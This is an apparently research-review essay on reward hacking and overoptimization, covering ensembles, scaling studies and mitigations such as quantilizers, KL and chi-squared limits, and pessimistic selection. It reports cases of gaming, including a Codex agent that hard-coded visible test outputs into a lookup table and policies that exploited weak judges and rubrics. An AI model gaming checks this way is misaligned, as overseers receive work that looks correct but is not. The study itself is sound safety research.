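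The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from different model families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the language model found formulaic answers that most of the evaluators accepted. The researchers didn't try using the minimum of the four verdicts or adding a variance penalty. Either might have delayed the collapse, but neither could have detected a mistake that all four evaluators made with equal confidence.

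A little outside evidence worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the true answers to 10% of the problems, and declined slightly when it had only 1%. This agrees with Afrin and Shihab's proof, but such evidence is easy to get in mathematics and hard to get for most of what people value. When Afrin and Shihab used two separate models as stand-ins for the true value, their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

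### How closely the experiments match the argument

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. were studying a practical problem with reward models and don't cite the Arbital page, but their results support Yudkowsky's doubts about caution. A penalty for uncertainty protects against errors where the system is unsure, but optimization then moves to errors where the system is confident.

The factual summaries are the closest match to his case of a target that is well known but wrong. The reward models learned to check whether the source text supports a summary, but people also want summaries to be informative. A short summary without numbers contains fewer claims that could be unsupported. The models may therefore have agreed because their estimates of T were correct, while T left out part of V.

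The list result looks more like a case of underestimated uncertainty. The raters hadn't preferred lists, so the labels gave no basis for rewarding them. The models all seem to have misjudged T in the same way, and their agreement hid the mistake. Nobody could distinguish this case from that of the factual summaries by the scores alone, but the remedies differ. More varied training data could correct how the models score lists, while fixing the summaries requires a better definition of the goal.

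In these experiments, a separate algorithm calculates the disagreement among the reward models and applies the penalty. The reward models don't reason about what their designers meant or look for evidence about T, and they can't decide that a person's objection has become uninformative. The brain-scan example depends on an AI that investigates T, resolves its uncertainty and then disregards people, so the experiments can't test it.

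The ensemble experiments offer only slight evidence on Yudkowsky's prediction that the protection from uncertainty will fade as systems improve. As reward models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, those with different pretraining continued to disagree, so their disagreement could still serve as a warning at the largest size. But all these models learned from a fixed set of preferences, while the prediction concerns a superintelligence that can find out for itself exactly what T recommends.

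## Does a more capable model make the divergence worse?

Yudkowsky predicted that the curse would grow with an AI's power. More power could mean searching more options (by drawing more answers or training for longer), being a larger model that can produce a wider range of behaviour, or being better at working out what people want. Arbital's reason for the prediction is the wider search, but better understanding could reduce the divergence by helping the AI find options that are actually good.

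Most experiments vary the model's size, which can change both its search and its understanding. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists published comparisons in which reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, worsens with scale, lessens, or hardly changes. The survey also covers other risks, and most of its comparisons involve only two to five model sizes. Canale adds that parameter count is an ambiguous measure of capability.

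### More search with the same model

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains a clear case of search causing the divergence. It gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set combined the same features, as real users would. The visible pass rate is the proxy U, the hidden pass rate stands in for V, and the difference is X.

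In one run, a search program asked OpenAI's Codex agent for successive versions of a C compiler and favoured those that did best on the visible tests. An early version was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. For a later version, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the table, but the user would have had a better program if the search had stopped at the genuine compiler.

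Such deliberate exploits were rare. Agents more often wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Longer searches didn't close the gap between the two pass rates, and in several settings it widened in the worst runs.

### Larger networks in simulated worlds

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) came closest to testing the prediction directly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They kept each reward fixed, trained neural networks of different sizes on it, and measured the intended reward, V. The largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

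Under five of the nine flawed rewards, V fell as the networks grew. One of these favored high average speed instead of short commutes, on a road where cars join a highway from a ramp. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 50 miles an hour if the car merges and at 60 if it doesn't. Merging gives an average speed of 50 over all 21 cars. Stopping raises the average to about 57, even though the people on the ramp never complete their commutes.

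In four of the five cases, V dropped suddenly because networks above a certain size switched to a different strategy. A developer who tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. This resembles what Yudkowsky called a context disaster.

Pan and colleagues also varied power in other ways. When they trained an agent for longer on one Riverraid reward, V rose at first and then fell. Finer control over a car's acceleration left U about the same but lowered V. In the epidemic task, giving the agent better information through more infection testing lowered V slightly without clearly changing U.

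V did not fall under the other four flawed rewards as the networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and penalized it for shooting, while V was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints, so U and V rose together. The kind of flaw also seems to matter. V fell under only one of the four rewards that measured the right things with the wrong weights, but under four of the five that measured something different or covered too small an area.

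These networks could learn what the designers wanted only from the flawed reward, so greater size gave them more ways to raise U without improving their understanding of V. Language models, by contrast, learn a great deal about people from general text before reward training begins.

### Larger language models against the same proxy

Gao and colleagues had thought a larger language model might overoptimize substantially faster. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimizing both against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. But both policies' gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. In reinforcement learning, the larger policy had moved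 less from its starting point after the same number of training steps.

One explanation they suggest is that this kind of training resembles Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A larger policy imitates human demonstrations more accurately, so it supplies a better prior, but the evidence and its errors stay the same.

In best-of-n sampling, two policies at the same KL divergence have chosen from the same number of answers, so this comparison holds the amount of search constant. A fivefold increase in size did not make the proxy easier to exploit at a given amount of search. The result is only weak evidence about a larger model that also searches more, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind. Two sizes are also too few to rule out a sudden change of the kind that Pan and colleagues saw.

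Canale cites a more favourable result, in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. Both learned by direct alignment, which adjusts a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy in effect serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy. Because larger proxies withstood more optimization in Gao and colleagues' experiment, this result can't isolate the effect of policy size.

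Raychev and colleagues kept the proxy fixed, using judges of 4 billion parameters to train policies of four sizes for about 460 steps. With a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest policy reached the highest gold rating, but its rating also started to decline first. With a judge that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better, and the largest peaked at step 450. The last column of the table shows how many Elo points higher the peak gold rating was with the verdict-only judge than with the reasoning judge.

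| Policy size (parameters) | Peak with the reasoning judge | Advantage of the verdict-only judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end | −35 |
| 1.7 billion | Near the end | 113 |
| 4 billion | About step 320 | 135 |
| 8 billion | About step 130 | 302 |

The choice of judge mattered more for larger policies. This would be expected if capable policies gain more from a good proxy and find the faults of a bad one sooner. But each setting had only one run, and the 95% interval for the largest advantage is 158 to 573 points. The 8-billion-parameter policy may also have peaked early because it learned faster and covered the same KL distance in fewer steps, without exploiting the judge any more at a given distance. The study's KL records are too unreliable to settle this.

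### Rubrics and wrongly credited answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the mistakes that models learn in training. Each medical question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria an answer met, and the policy's reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger models judged the same answers by the same rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, keeping the questions, judges and training settings the same.

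Every 25 training steps, the study measured the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected. This share started near 39% at every policy size and rose by about 25 percentage points. By the end, the weak judge gave all three policies similar scores, while the stronger judges scored the larger policies higher. The overall gap between the weak and stronger judges' scores was therefore smaller for the larger policies, even though their new credits were wrong about as often as the smaller policies' were.

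The measure counts a criterion as new again if it loses its credit and then regains it. Some of the rise may therefore come from borderline criteria that switch back and forth late in training, when few criteria are left to learn.

Larger policies didn't consistently peak earlier here. The stronger judges' scores peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one, and step 400, the end of the run, for the largest. The declines were also small. Keeping the version of each policy that the weak judge scored highest would have lost at most 1.8% of the stronger judges' best score. Each size had only one run, so the order of the peaks could be due to chance.

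The quality of the training judge mattered more. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong reached 65%. With a much more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The stronger judges also used the rubric, so their high scores don't prove that the answers were good. With the rubric, the three stronger models preferred the answers of the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the more accurate judge to the original model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalized mistakes or padding. In Arbital's terms, the better judge brought the estimate U closer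 to the target T, but T left out part of V. The comparison of policy sizes relies on rubric scores, so it can't show whether larger policies exploited these omissions more.

### When larger models exploit the reward less

In some experiments, larger models exploited the reward less. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Their crudest reward scored only the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusing. A model with 235 billion parameters then judged whether each response exploited the reward. The share judged to exploit it fell from 42.6% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion.

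Even so, 54.9% of the largest model's responses were worse than those of the baseline it started from. A better reward, which also compared responses with reference answers, lowered the share of responses that exploited the reward to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest.

The benefit of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a deliberately extreme test, Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalized everything else. With the algorithm DAPO, increasing the model from 2 to 8 billion parameters reduced the share of responses that exploited the reward from 67.2% to 45.5%. With RLOO, it stayed at 67% to 68%. In the smallest model, RLOO had also raised the proxy reward fastest, which fits the idea that harder optimization can cancel the benefit of a larger model.

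Zhao and colleagues likewise found smaller gaps between scores on visible and hidden tests in more capable coding models, though no model's gap was zero. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They held the tasks and tests fixed, but the models came from different developers and some worked inside different coding tools.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the smaller gap mostly reflects better results on the hidden ones. A weak model may fail hidden tests because combining features is hard, even if it never looks for a loophole. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25. The benchmark therefore shows that stronger models write better programs for a given visible score, but not that they are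 worse at finding exploits such as the lookup table, which took some skill to devise.

### How both can improve together

These findings are compatible because a more capable model can be better at raising V and better at raising X. What an experiment reports depends on which of these grows faster and on what the researchers hold equal. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that the true value is

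V = start + d − 0.25d²,

where d is the distance from the starting policy, and that the proxy is start + 1.2d. The smaller policy starts at 0. The larger starts at 1.5 and moves one and a half times as far in each training step.

| Policy | Distance | Proxy | True value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, after 400 steps | 2 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Larger, after 400 steps | 3 | 5.1 | 2.25 | 2.85 |
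| Larger, stopped at the same distance | 2 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

At equal distance, the two policies have the same gap and the same peak, as in Gao and colleagues' comparison. After equal training, the larger policy has a higher true value but twice the gap, and it passed its peak at about step 267. This would resemble the result with the reasoning judge. If both policies reach the proxy's maximum, as models nearly do on the visible tests in *SpecBench*, the policy with the higher true value has the smaller gap.

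The example shows only that the findings can be consistent with each other. It assumes that a larger policy moves faster, which isn't always true. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the larger policy moved more slowly.

### Isolating the prediction

Yudkowsky's prediction is strongest when the target T is itself wrong, so a clean test would keep T's flaw fixed and vary the model and the amount of search separately. For example, researchers could use a gold model to define V, then create T by adding a bonus for confident wording, which V doesn't reward. They would train policies of several sizes on T, with several amounts of search for each size, and train matching policies on V.

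The loss caused by the flaw is the difference in V between the two matching policies. Arbital's explanation would gain support if this loss grew with the amount of search while model size stayed fixed. If it grew with model size at a fixed amount of search, larger models would be more dangerous for some other reason, such as a wider range of exploits. To test the effect of understanding, the researchers could tell some policies about the flaw but not others. An agent that simply maximizes T would have no reason to act on the information.

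Policies trained on V are needed for comparison because a more capable policy can achieve a higher true value even as the loss from training on T grows. Suppose a small policy achieves a true value of 5 when trained on V and 4 when trained on T, while a large one achieves 9 and 6. A researcher who looked only at the policies trained on T would see the true value rise from 4 to 6 and miss that the loss had tripled from 1 to 3.

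## Limiting how hard the proxy is optimized

Designers can make the AI optimize its existing proxy less hard instead of improving the proxy. The Arbital page mentions two ways to do this. In mild optimization, the AI aims for a good result without pushing U as high as it will go. Yudkowsky considers this a direct way to address the central difficulty. In a conservative strategy, the AI stays close to plans, or examples of the goal, that people have already approved, so it never searches the much larger space where errors are more likely.

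Yudkowsky warns that if the definition of "mild" has a loophole that allows a lot of optimization, the search may find it. For example, if programmers define mild optimization as examining no more than 1,000 plans, one of those plans could be to build a second AI that examines a billion. Similarly, if the conservative boundary is slightly wrong, the search may end up in the region where it is wrong. Still, Yudkowsky thinks that a version that works most of the time could prevent some disasters.

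### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, turned mild optimization into a precise rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement of the paper describes an AI whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those human traders take. It ranks these actions by U and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so q = 0.01 means the top 1%.

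Keeping only the top fraction q makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. If c is any kind of harm that is never negative, it follows that

E[c] under the quantilizer ≤ E[c] under the trusted distribution / q.

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If human traders would cause a crash once in a million tries, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000. The bound holds even for harms that nobody thought of, however the system ranks the actions. But if the traders would cause a crash once in 50 tries, the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%.

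Garrabrant's example, in which V equals U for the numbers from 0 to 999 but is zero at 1,000, reaches the bound. The error averages about 1 over all the numbers. A quantilizer that picks from the top ten numbers, about 1% of the total, has an average error of 100 and an average V of 895.5, while a maximizer picks 1,000 and gets a V of zero.

*Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, describes choosing q as trading capability for safety. In this example, a larger q can improve both. Picking from the top 45 numbers instead of the top ten raises the average V to 955.8, because the quantilizer picks the one bad number less often. Beyond 45, the average falls as the quantilizer includes more low numbers.

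Best-of-n sampling can multiply expected harm by at most n, because the chosen answer's harm can't exceed the total harm of the n answers drawn from the policy, which averages n times the harm of a single answer. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but the quantilizer gets slightly more proxy reward. If the proxy reward U is normally distributed, the top 1% of answers average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 averages 2.51.

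The 1/q bound applies to a single choice. If a system takes ten steps and quantilizes each one with q = 0.1, some sequences of steps can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as they were under the trusted distribution. To keep the overall bound at 1/q, designers would have to quantilize whole plans, which requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

### Worley's objection to weak optimization

Worley argues that trying to optimize a measure, "however weakly", makes people more likely to miss their target. He notes that even a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough, is disappointed more often than pleasantly surprised. This is true, but the agent may still do better than it would by choosing at random. In Garrabrant's normal example, an agent that takes the first option with a proxy score U of at least 1 expects 1.83 on average and gets a true value of 0.92, compared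 with zero for a random option.

In his 2019 forum post and the discussion below it, Worley said that mild optimization only weakens the bias behind the curse. He didn't expect it to help unless it could bound the divergence no matter how strong the optimization became. He also doubted that a system could optimize weakly enough to be safe and still do better than picking at random.

One commenter thought Worley was too dismissive of quantilizers. Another replied that somebody who helps a friend write a post without trying as hard as possible isn't acting at random. The same commenter pointed out that the curse applies even to buying apples at a grocery store, so its presence doesn't show that a particular AI design will cause a catastrophe. Another suggestion was that the first superhuman AI might have limited power, so reducing the problem could be enough. Worley replied that he expected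 AI to improve too quickly for people to notice and correct small deviations.

The quantilizer meets Worley's own condition. With q = 0.01, its average upward error is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution, however many actions the system considers. Worley is right that the bias remains. In the normal example, the top 1% of options have an average U of 3.77, twice their average V of 1.88. But this weak optimization still gives a higher average V than a random choice, though a lower one than taking the best of a million options, which gives about 3.4.

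The bound doesn't show that a quantilizer would be useful. Thomas Kwa cautions that limits of this kind need a starting policy that is already capable. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes good actions, like harmful ones, at most 100 times as likely as they are under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy would find a cure for some disease once in a billion tries, the quantilizer would find it at most once in 10 million. Designers could raise this limit by making q much smaller, but the bound on harm would then be much weaker.

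### KL penalties and fresh reward models

Developers of language models usually limit optimization with a KL penalty, even though the penalty can fail in theory when rewards are heavy-tailed. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength in their reinforcement learning experiments and found that it acted like early stopping. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the gold reward was the same as without a penalty.

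The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, so the researchers turned it off in their other experiments. They warn that the result may be especially sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm also slows the policy's drift by discouraging large changes from one update to the next. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they don't know why.

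Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts for this method, without testing it. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If α and β stay the same throughout and the distances add up, each stage contributes

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)),

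and all k stages together give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward of a policy trained on one reward model peaks at 1.36 and falls back to zero at a distance of 7.4. A policy trained on four reward models in turn would have a gold reward of 5.1 at that distance.

This prediction is probably too optimistic. The formula implies that using k reward models makes the peak k times as high and k times as far away, for any k. If the starting policy's gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, no method can gain more than 1.41 in gold reward per unit of distance. In the example, the formula exceeds this limit at about 17 reward models. Gao and colleagues likewise say that the result can hold only up to some maximum k.

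Retraining also leaves the α term unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the losses they attribute to ordinary noise. The benefit comes from the β term, which they attribute mostly to unfamiliar answers. This makes sense, since new comparisons let the reward model learn from the answers the policy now gives. But if the people making the comparisons consistently prefer persuasive wrong answers, collecting more of their comparisons won't correct the mistake.

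### Stopping before the true value falls

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) show how to find a safe point to stop optimizing if designers know roughly how wrong the proxy is.

A policy can be described by how often it visits each state and what it does there. In a finite world, the possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Training on the proxy U moves the policy in U's direction. If the angle between U and the true reward V is less than 90 degrees, this also raises V, at least until the policy reaches a face of the shape. The policy then has to move along the face, which may lower V even though it still raises U.

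Suppose designers know that the angle between U and V is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to U can lower V only if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which means U rises at less than sin θ times its fastest possible rate. The rule is therefore to stop training as soon as the proxy's rate of improvement, per unit of movement, drops below that fraction of its fastest rate. The cutoff is half the fastest rate for θ = 30 degrees and 17% for θ = 10 degrees.

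The rule guarantees that V won't rise and then fall during training. If the proxy's rate of improvement only decreases, the rule also finds the point on the training path with the highest worst-case V, across every V of a given size within the angle θ. If that assumption fails, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents the fall. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and V may fall as much as it would without the rule.

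Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated networks of states. V fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule and in none with it. But on average the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

The loss is high because the rule stops as soon as any V within the angle θ could fall, even if most of them would keep rising. In about four fifths of the experiments, there was no fall to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method when avoiding a fall is essential. It needs a trustworthy value of θ and an estimate of how often the policy visits each state, which is resource-intensive to obtain in large worlds. They suggest designers could estimate θ by having experts judge the true reward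 of some behaviour.

### Why a chi-squared limit can work where a KL limit fails

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replace the angle with a correlation. They call U a proxy for V if the two have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. They use the chi-squared divergence, χ², to measure how far an optimized policy has moved from the starting policy. For each action, they divide its probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the starting policy, subtract one, and square the result. The divergence is the average of these squares over the starting policy's actions.

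Their theorem is

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in U − √((1 − r²) χ²)),

where both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy. For example, suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 1. If U has risen by 0.9, V must have risen by at least 0.375. If U has risen by only 0.5, V could have fallen by up to 0.125.

The proof is short. With U and V in standard deviations from their means,

U = rV + √(1 − r²) Z,

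where Z is whatever part of U has no correlation with V under the starting policy. Z has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. By a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can't raise the average of such a quantity by more than √χ². Subtracting the largest possible contribution from Z and dividing by r gives the theorem.

Unlike many of the earlier theorems, this one doesn't require the errors to be independent of V. It also doesn't require light tails, as long as U and V have finite standard deviations.

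A KL limit gives no such guarantee because it penalizes very unlikely behaviour too weakly. If the optimized policy makes an action a million times as likely, each use of that action adds about 14 to the KL divergence but about a million to χ². The earlier policy that gave an answer with a reward above one billion once in 100,000 tries had a KL divergence of only 0.0005 nats but a χ² of about 10¹⁷. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a χ² of 99, so its average error can't rise by more than about ten standard deviations.

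Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in three of the simulated tasks Pan and colleagues had used, and in a chatbot whose true reward came from a larger reward model. Some penalties compared only the actions the two policies would choose in each situation, while others also compared how often the policies reached each situation. The table gives each method's true reward at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

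| Method | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as for actions |
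| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as for actions |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. In the glucose task, making the penalty cover the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions improved results much more than the choice between KL and χ² did. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step has barely changed its actions, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives single answers, penalizing actions alone is the same as penalizing situations and actions together. There, the advantage of χ² over KL was 0.13, less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

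The theorem therefore has stronger support than the claim that χ² works better in practice. To set the penalty as the theorem suggests, designers need to know r, which requires some measurements of V. In the simulated tasks, they also need a second neural network to estimate how far the policy has moved. That estimate is also learned, so Yudkowsky's warning about imperfect definitions applies to it too.

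### Pessimistic choice among many answers

A similar limit works without training the policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first explain why best-of-n can fail. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so the chosen answer's average squared error is at most nε², and its average error is at most ε√n. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for 100 answers. For 10,000 answers it is 1, the largest error possible, so it no longer rules anything out. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss grows at about this rate.

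Increasing n, the number of answers drawn, makes it more likely that a good one is among them, but it also selects more strongly for a high proxy score. Developers can look for the best n by checking answers against the true value, though Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know, for each prompt, the n at which the true value of the selected answer starts to decline.

Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

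(U − cut-off)/λ

if U is above the cut-off, and by zero otherwise. Here λ is the strength of a χ² penalty, and the method sets the cut-off so that the new probabilities add up to one. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.02, the cut-off is 0.8. The highest-scoring answers become ten times as likely as before, and the chosen answer has an average score of 0.93. A quantilizer would treat all the answers above its cut-off equally, whereas this method favours the higher-scoring ones.

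Drawing more answers makes the method follow this rule more accurately, but doesn't make the rule more selective. For a fixed λ, the true value therefore has a floor, however many answers the policy draws. It may still decline toward that floor.

In tests with one small language model and 8,192 answers per question, the pessimistic method helped most when the reward model was poor. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which could be chance. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences on other tasks were not statistically significant, even though Huang and colleagues used the best λ for their method. They suspect that best-of-n is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

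Yu and colleagues consider this approach too conservative, because it penalizes every departure from the starting policy in the same way, even when the reward model scores the answer correctly. Their alternative, which they call caution, penalizes each answer separately for being unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the answer's score.

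In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first out of 1,000. With the penalty, this answer dropped to 996th. For another question, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first. Part of the method's success may therefore come from favouring answers in the expected format.

The penalty network had learned only from grade-school mathematics, but Yu and colleagues also used it on competition mathematics and a set of difficult problems from other fields. They compared three ways of choosing among 512 answers.

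| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Difficult problems from other fields | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best. Even on grade-school mathematics, adding the reward model to the penalty improved the result by less than one percentage point. This supports conservative strategies when the proxy is poor. But picking familiar answers can only help if the policy's typical answers are reasonably good, which is a version of Kwa's caveat.

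The method's definition of "familiar" can also go wrong. When Yu and colleagues used a larger network for the penalty, it predicted the reward model's activity more accurately, but final accuracy on grade-school mathematics was only 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller networks. They attribute this to the larger network also predicting well on unfamiliar answers, so that it penalized them too little.
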